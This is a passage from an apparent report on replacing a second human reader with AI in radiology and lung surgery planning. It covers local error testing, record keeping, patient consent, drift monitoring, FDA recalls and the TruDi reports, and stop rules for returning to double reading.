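Two models would still be wrong with both checks, and eight with the surgeon alone. Dropping the radiologist therefore adds six serious errors in 400 operations, or 1.5 per 100, which is over the limit even before allowing for chance. The unit should also count the correct models that either person wrongly changed, because the table overstates the benefit of a check that introduces errors.

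The answer may differ between groups of patients. Of the 400 patients, 90 belong to the group that the unit had listed as harder, and the other 310 are ordinary patients. The table gives four possible results, including two ways the six errors could be split between the groups. The upper limits are for the ordinary patients.

| Errors only the radiologist found, ordinary patients | Same, harder patients | Upper limit per 100 ordinary patients | Answer |
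|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Just under 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 6 | Just under 1 | Yes for ordinary patients, no for harder ones |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Not yet |
| 4 | 2 | 2.9 | No |

If the unit applies its limit to all 400 patients together, the first result allows it to drop the check for everyone, because the upper limit on their combined error rate is 0.75 per 100. The 90 harder patients alone are too few to meet the unit's limit, since even zero errors among them would be compatible with a rate of more than three per 100. A cautious unit would therefore keep the radiologist for that group at first.

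With the second result, the radiologist would check about 29 models a year instead of 130, which saves about 25 hours. The third result is the most awkward because the observed rate, one extra error in 310 patients (0.3 per 100), is well below the limit, but the true rate could be above it. The unit would need about 475 ordinary patients in total, with no further extra error. Collecting the rest would take more than a year and a half, and the check would stay in place until then. The unit should also have agreed beforehand that it might extend the test, because a team that keeps adding patients until it gets the answer it wants will eventually get it by chance.

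### Who decides, and who may stop it

Surgeons may welcome a faster plan and radiology departments the time saved, so neither should decide alone. The Royal College of Radiologists asks the working group to declare conflicts of interest at the start and throughout the project, and to be clear about who recommends and who decides. If an immediate and significant safety concern arises, it wants the hospital to stop using the product until the maker has fixed it. The College's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) adds that one named person should be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

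A unit that has dropped a reader can also respond to a problem by bringing back the radiologist's check while still using the software. This requires a radiologist who has the time and still has the skill, so the approval should name who would resume the work and how quickly. Any surgeon should also be able to request a radiologist's check for a single patient without giving a reason.

### The service record

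A hospital needs one record of why it let AI replace the second reader and another of what happened to each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists asks teams to document their early decisions on an agreed template. The table shows what the service record should contain if a team is to remove the second reader.

| Item | What someone may need to find out later |
|---|---|
| Published evidence, with software versions | Whether anyone had tested this arrangement and this version |
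| Local results, with the limit and the date the team set it | Whether the results met the limit, and whether anyone changed the limit afterwards |
| Hazard log | Whether the team had foreseen this kind of error, and what it did to prevent it |
| Exclusions | Whether this patient should have had a second check |
| Approval, with names and interests | Who accepted the risk, and whether they had ties to the maker |
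| Review date | Whether the approval was still valid when the patient had surgery |

The hazard log lists what could go wrong, how likely it is, how badly it could harm a patient and what the hospital does about it. The College wants the log to fit the AI's intended purpose and to cover both missed abnormalities and false alarms. For the thoracic unit, one hazard would be that the model omits an artery to the segment. The existing log may well list the radiologist's check as the safeguard. Once the unit drops that check, the entry is wrong, and the unit has to reassess the hazard with only the surgeon's comparison in place.

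The NHS says organisations must analyse the clinical risks of any digital technology they adopt, and must not adopt a product that fails the safety standards. By law, however, care organisations must for now only "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although later versions are likely to require compliance under newer powers. NHS England also concedes that the present standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. The focus groups in its review supported stricter requirements for high-risk uses and more flexibility elsewhere. A thoracic unit can already apply that idea by keeping a much fuller hazard log for an unchecked surgical plan than for software that reorders a reading list.

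### The case record

| Item | What someone may need to find out later |
|---|---|
| Software version, date and time | Whether the unit had tested the version that made this model, and which other patients had models from it |
| Input, including the scan used, its slice thickness and any contrast dye | Whether the scan was suitable, and whether the software gives the same result again |
| Output, both before and after anyone edited it | Whether the software or a person introduced the error |
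| What the clinician looked at, and in which order | Whether the decision rested on the scan or only on the model |
| Any disagreement and how it was settled | Who chose between the scan and the model, and why |

Suppose a surgeon cuts an artery that wasn't in the model. If the hospital has kept only the final version, nobody can tell whether the software left the artery out or a person deleted it while tidying the image. The hospital needs both the software's original output and the final version to decide whether to complain to the maker or retrain its staff.

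Guidance supports most of these items. Gleeson and colleagues want every software contribution to a radiology report to be identifiable, with logs that give the date and time of each AI decision. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to record the versions of the scanners and other software that supply the AI, because changes to them can affect its performance. DECIDE-AI calls for researchers to report the inputs, how users saw the output and reached the final decision, and why users departed from the AI's advice. These items are meant for study reports, so recording them for each patient in routine care is an inference.

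What the clinician looked at is the hardest item to record honestly. A surgeon can tick a "compared with scan" box without comparing anything, and a computer log can show that the scan was open but not that anyone followed an artery through it. The surgeon's own list of vessels, saved before the model opens, is better evidence. The College recommends training users to make their own interpretation first, and suggests that requiring an extra click to see the AI's findings can help. The hospital could go further and keep the model locked until the surgeon has saved the list.

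Software can fill in the version, input, output and times. The surgeon then only has to complete the list and write a sentence or two about any disagreement, which is short enough that it might get done.

### If the unit is too small

A hospital that removes 30 lung segments a year would need ten years to collect 300 patients, and the software would change long before then. The College similarly says that prospective trials may report on AI that is already out of date. A strict test can therefore seem to permanently exclude small hospitals, even if their surgeons are excellent.

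One answer is to run the test jointly. Ten such hospitals could collect 300 patients in a year if they used the same software version, definition of a serious error and rules. In its monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists encourages hospitals to share audit results and says they can use its AI registry to find others with the same tool. Its deployment guidance notes that imaging networks can buy software together. It also recommends shared sets of images with confirmed diagnoses, on which a network could test each update, but notes that few such sets exist yet.

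But pooling results can hide a weak hospital. Suppose dropping the check causes no extra errors at nine hospitals but affects five patients in every 100 at the tenth, perhaps because of its scanner. The tenth hospital still has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no extra errors in its 30 patients, in which case all ten would pass. So each hospital also needs to look for obvious local problems, for instance by running the software on its own difficult scans. A shared set of images tests only the software unless the hospital's own surgeons also read them.

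A team could also remove only part of the check. The radiologist could keep checking the harder patients, or check only the models that differ from the surgeon's list. If the lists differ from the model in 60 of the larger unit's 400 patients, the radiologist would check 60 models instead of 400 under the second rule. In three of the six errors that only the radiologist found, the surgeon had listed the artery correctly but then accepted the model. The radiologist would still check those three models. In the other three, the surgeon and the software had missed the same artery, so the list and the model would agree and no one would look again. Three extra errors in 400 is a rate of 0.75 per 100, with an upper limit of about 1.9, so the rule alone still fails the unit's test.

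But small hospitals also have the least to gain from dropping the check. At 15 minutes each, 30 checks take seven and a half hours a year. Planning 300 stored operations at the same pace would take a surgeon 75 hours, as long as ten years of checks. Even at the larger unit, working through 400 scans would take a surgeon and a radiologist 100 hours each, and dropping the check would then save 25 to 33 hours a year. A test this size is hard to justify for one hospital, but makes sense for a network that could use the result at all its hospitals.

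A hospital with no radiologist who can trace lung vessels could send its scans to one elsewhere in the network. If that isn't possible, its surgeons are already working without a radiologist's check, and the hospital needs to ask whether the software improves on what they do now.

### What patients are told and what they accept

The Royal College of Radiologists says that patients have a right to know how hospitals use their data, and wants staff training to cover informed consent and patients' questions. This doesn't settle whether teams should tell patients that a second person no longer checks the result. There is a good case for telling them, because "AI-assisted planning" sounds like an extra safeguard when the patient may be losing one.

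If the thoracic unit got the second result, it could tell its ordinary patients that software makes the model, that the surgeon compares it with the scan, and that a radiologist no longer does. It could add that a test on 310 similar patients found no serious error that only the radiologist would have caught, but couldn't rule out such errors in nearly one in 100 patients. A patient who wants the radiologist's check could still have it, which would take 15 minutes of staff time. Screening programmes can't offer this as easily, because many requests for a second human reader would use up the staff time that the AI was meant to save.

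Surveys on breast imaging show fairly consistent resistance to having no human reader. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 1,534 patients at a clinic for people with breast symptoms answered a questionnaire in 2024. About 61% agreed to a radiologist and an AI tool reading their mammogram, while 67% objected to AI as the only reader. Two thirds would prefer a radiologist to review their mammogram even if AI proved more accurate. The 61% doesn't show support for dropping a second radiologist, because patients may have pictured the AI as an addition rather than a replacement.

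Studies that compare specific arrangements find less agreement:

- Australian women in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* consistently rejected AI alone, but were divided over AI as an aid, AI in place of one radiologist and triage. Those who preferred an aid liked the fact that two radiologists would still read every mammogram.
- *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most women wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI. It also cites a Norwegian study in which women preferred one radiologist plus AI, and a Dutch one in which they wanted the radiologist to read first.
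- Swedish women strongly supported AI both with a doctor and on its own, according to a study cited in *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*. Studies in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy found less support for AI on its own.

British women, as the Serbian paper also notes, supported triage least and were more favourable to AI as an aid or as a replacement for one reader. Yet triage has the strongest evidence, thanks to MASAI, and a programme that adopts it may have to explain this mismatch.

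None of these surveys covered surgery. A patient about to have part of a lung removed may care more about a second check than a woman at a routine screen, or may trust the surgeon to arrange whatever is needed. The thoracic unit could ask its own patients before it drops the second check.

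## How does a team find out that the arrangement has stopped being safe?

A hospital tests a new arrangement with the scanners, software, staff and patients it has at the time, and all of these change. When two people read every case, the hospital learns about misses without having to look for them. In the Dutch screening programme, second readers found 82 cancers that the first readers had missed, and the programme knew about these within weeks. The 162 interval cancers came to light over the next two years. A programme that drops its second readers no longer gets the early information and has to wait for the interval cancers.

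When AI replaces the second reader, the human reader and the AI can still disagree, and arbitration shows which was probably right. But when both miss the same cancer, there is no disagreement to record. Under triage, most of the mammograms that the single reader judges normal get no second opinion.

The usual ways of monitoring AI also depend on a person having done the work separately. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports afterwards, which is impossible if no radiologist has reported the case. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed and runs. For three that outline anatomy, the clinic keeps the outlines its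 staff have corrected, which show where the software went wrong. A hospital that stops correcting outlines also stops collecting this evidence. Nash and colleagues say that waiting for staff to report incidents is no substitute, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

### Why a random sample finds so little

A team can have a second person read a random sample of cases, but when misses are rare, a small sample will often contain none. Suppose one reader with AI clears 10,000 cases a year and misses disease in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample contains 500 cases and, on average, 0.5 missed cases. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰, or 61%.

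| True misses per 1,000 | Misses in 10,000 cases | Expected in a sample of 500 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 8% |

If the miss rate doubled, the sample would still contain no misses in more than a third of years. Finding one miss would also do little to show whether the rate had changed, because one miss is common at all three rates.

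To detect a doubling of the miss rate reliably, the team would have to re-read about 10,000 cases, in which it would expect ten misses at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it raised the alarm at 16 misses, it would have a false alarm just under 5% of the time and would catch a doubling 84% of the time. If it re-read 500 cases a year, this would take 20 years. To do it in one year, the team would have to re-read every case, which means going back to double reading.

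Even this assumes that the second person spots every miss. In the English screening data, second readers flagged at best about half of the cancers that the first readers had missed, so the expected number found in the sample is closer to 0.25. A small random sample is still worth having because it can reveal a gross failure, but it can't show that a low miss rate has stayed low.

### Where else to look

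If the AI gives scores, the team can choose to read the cleared cases just below its operating point, which are more likely to contain a miss. Suppose six of the ten misses are among the 500 cleared cases with the highest scores. Reading those 500 would find up to six misses, compared with an expected 0.5 from 500 cases chosen at random. But the other four misses have low scores, and a software fault might make misses of that kind more common. A team that read 400 of the borderline cases and a random 100 of the remaining 9,500 would expect to find only about 0.04 low-scoring misses.

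Later diagnoses reveal missed cancers at any score, but slowly. At MASAI's rate, a service that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 interval cancers, but chance alone could produce anywhere from 8 to 24. The records also have to be complete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's mammography program at five British screening services, found that local databases could lack some of the interval cancers recorded in the national system. A service that relied on its own database could therefore look safer than it was.

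A surgical team finds out much sooner if it compares the plan with what the surgeon finds. The surgeon could list the vessels exposed and divided, and someone else could compare that list with the saved model. None of the monitoring studies described here tested this method, but it would probably produce usable numbers. At the Korean study's rate of two wrong artery counts in 34 patients, a unit with 130 operations a year would record seven or eight mismatches, and a rise to 15 would stand out. The comparison can't reveal an artery that nobody exposed. Surgeons who know the model may also see what they expect, though it would help to have someone who hasn't seen the model review a video of the operation.

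Teams can also watch the AI's own output. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform with stored chest X-rays and two commercial AI programs at two NHS trusts. It uses a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence that the AI's behaviour has changed. Suppose the AI normally flags 10% of films, and the team wants to know if the odds of a flag have doubled:

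- each flagged film adds ln(2 ÷ 1.1) = 0.60 to the total
- each unflagged film subtracts ln(1.1) = 0.095, but the total never goes below zero

While the AI works normally, the subtractions outweigh the additions, so the total stays low. If the odds of a flag double, the total rises by about 0.03 per film on average until it crosses a preset limit.

Such a chart can show that the AI flags more or fewer cases than before, but it can hardly detect a rise in missed cancers. In the study of five screening services, Google's program flagged about 650 of every 10,000 women, and about 93 of those flagged had cancer or developed it by the next screen. If the program started missing 20 of those cancers, the number of flags would fall from 650 to 630, but chance alone can move that number by about 50 either way.

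Edit and override rates are the easiest information to collect and to misread. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's output on 180 films, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI was stable at one trust and rose at the other. Neither program changed during the study, so an improvement in the AI can't explain the rise. The investigators suspect growing automation bias, although the readers may also have learned how to use the software. Some of the investigators work for the company that makes the platform.

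A falling override rate can therefore look like success when people have stopped checking. As with unedited contours in radiotherapy, the team can find out whether this has happened only by redoing a sample without the AI. Raw counts can also be misleading for simpler reasons. At the Mayo Clinic, recorded responses to one program's results jumped because a new user was clicking on the wrong program.

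### What moves the scores

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program at two London screening services for about two months, starting in late 2023, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the program was flagging far more women for recall than intended, so they raised the threshold.

| | AI recall rate, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall rate, new threshold | First reader, same period |
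|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The program still separated women with cancer from women without it as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the scores. Newer imaging machines were probably one reason. In the older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The program's recall rate was meant to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, but Service 2 missed that target by a wide margin even after the adjustment.

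Too many recalls attract attention because they create work, but staff may welcome a drop in recalls. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines and 8 on GE machines, but only 3 on Philips machines. With the same threshold for all three makes, the program failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers found at screening on the Philips machines, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two.

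A lower threshold for the Philips machines reduced those 12 misses to eight. Blum and colleagues therefore suggest that a service may have to stop using the AI on some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results could be worse in practice. If a service following MASAI's rules had replaced its Siemens machines with Philips ones, it could have seen fewer mammograms go to a second reader and concluded that the AI was saving more time.

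Other changes can have similar effects:

- **Imaging protocol:** AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the settings used to take a mammogram affect how well both AI and radiologists interpret it. At the Mayo Clinic, someone changed the name of a type of MRI scan, and a program that traces nerve pathways in the brain stopped receiving any scans. A weekly count of runs revealed the fault.
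- **Software:** A new version of the AI can change its scores, and so can an upgrade to the scanner's own software when the AI hasn't changed at all.
- **Patients:** At women's first screens, Google's program recalled 7.1% and the first readers 11.8%. At later screens, it recalled more women than they did. A service that invited many more first-time attenders would see a different pattern of disagreement without any fault in the AI.

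Drift isn't inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study that found deterioration over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The combinations came from many fields, so the figure doesn't predict how many medical products will deteriorate.

Weekly screening figures vary so much that a gradual change is easy to miss, and a decline in performance for one group of women is even harder to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They equate this to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but their services found roughly eight cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

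### Updates from the maker

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It assesses and documents smaller changes itself. The FDA can also approve a "predetermined change control plan", similar to the advance plans proposed for Britain. Changes that follow the plan and pass its tests need no new application. In the EU, the maker's notified body must approve significant changes to a certified device. Neither system tests the new version on a particular hospital's scanners or with its readers.

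The hospital can run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored cases with known outcomes and compare the results case by case. Suppose both versions find 90 of 100 known cancers, but the new one misses five that the old one found and finds five that the old one missed. Its sensitivity is unchanged. But if the radiologist also misses the first five and would have found the other five anyway, the service finds five fewer cancers. The hospital therefore needs to measure again how much the AI's errors overlap with the radiologist's, as well as the AI's accuracy.

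The team should also check the threshold. The program de Vries and colleagues used in the Aberdeen study comes with six preset operating points, which are validated on local cases with known outcomes before live use. A thoracic unit could run each new version on its collection of scans with rare arteries and look at every vessel that appears or disappears between versions. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends recording who approved each update and planning how to return to the previous version.

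A new scanner poses a harder problem, because the hospital has no past cases from it with known outcomes. Two people could read every scan from it for the first few months, which would protect patients and build up cases for testing the AI.

### The TruDi reports

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examines the hazards of adding AI to an existing surgical device. The device, the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to it.

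Before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly because the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid reportedly leaked from around one patient's brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after injury to a major artery.

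Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One claims that the device was arguably safer before AI was added, and that Acclarent had set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed the system but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' claims.

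The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish the cause. FDA reports often lack detail, makers' trade secrets are blacked out, and several reports may describe the same event. The reports also don't show how many operations used the device. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen about tenfold without any change in risk. Publicity about AI may also have made people more likely to report problems. And an injury during an operation that used the device may have been unrelated to the AI.

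A hospital can collect better evidence about its own devices by recording every use and the software version, so that it can calculate rates before and after an update. It also needs to keep the records long enough. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw data for only 30 days, and they lost part of their results for one trust because they extracted the data too late.

### What recalls add

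Regulators and makers sometimes act on problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device and a recall separately. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

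A later study supports that link less strongly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other features, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one. Both estimates were very uncertain.

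In the same study, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had been recalled, but only 2.1% of standalone software products. Standalone software may be safer, but its makers can also fix many faults with an ordinary update, and the first study didn't count updates that weren't labelled as recalls. A hospital shouldn't take the absence of a recall as evidence that its software still works. The early recalls are a reason to monitor newly authorised products most closely, especially if nobody has tested them on patients.

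### When to go back to two readers

Before anything goes wrong, a team should decide what would make it bring back the second reader. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules", and *High Time for Pathology AI* distinguishes warning thresholds from stop thresholds. Some events justify returning to two readers immediately, while others need an explanation first. The responses below are suggestions based on the evidence above.

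| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI returns no result, or the number of runs falls to zero | A second person reads those cases the same day |
| The hospital installs a new scanner or an untested version of the AI | Two people read the affected cases until a local test succeeds |
| The AI's flag rate leaves its preset range | Check for changes in machines, patients and settings within days, and bring back the second reader if nothing explains it |
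| Edits or overrides fall sharply | Someone redoes a sample of accepted cases without the AI |
| Serious errors reach a preset number | The second check returns for everyone until the team finds the cause |
| Nobody has collected the outcome data by the agreed date | The approval lapses |

Too many automatic triggers would cause frequent interruptions. If a team checks 20 measures every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about ten false alarms a year. Stop thresholds should therefore cover only a few measures that are closely related to harm.

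Suppose the thoracic unit from the earlier example has dropped the radiologist's check but plans to restore it if the unit records two serious planning errors in a year that a radiologist would probably have caught. With 130 operations a year and a true rate of 0.3 such errors per 100, the unit would restore the check unnecessarily in about 6% of years. If the rate rose to 3 per 100, it would restore the check within a year about 90% of the time, provided that surgeons noticed and recorded the errors.

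The rule is useless if nobody is available to do the checks. Nash and colleagues put Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. A service that screens 10,000 women a year and saves 44% of its readings, as in MASAI, would need another 8,800 readings a year, or about 170 a week, if it went back to double reading. It may already have given that time to other work. It would still have some second readers for mammograms that the AI can't process, but those made up fewer than one in ten mammograms in the London study.

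The thoracic unit would need only about 33 hours of a radiologist's time a year, so it is more likely to lack skill than time. A radiologist who hasn't traced lung vessels for three years may be slow or out of practice. At the Mayo Clinic, staff correct the software's outlines of head and neck arteries every day, so they can take over when it fails. The typical turnaround still rises from 19 to 44 minutes.

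A hospital could keep the human second check going for one week in every quarter. This would cover about 8% of its cases, keep people in practice and show whether the hospital can still staff the work. If it can't find enough people even for a planned week, it needs to make an agreement with another hospital or decide in advance which patients will wait when the AI has to be switched off.
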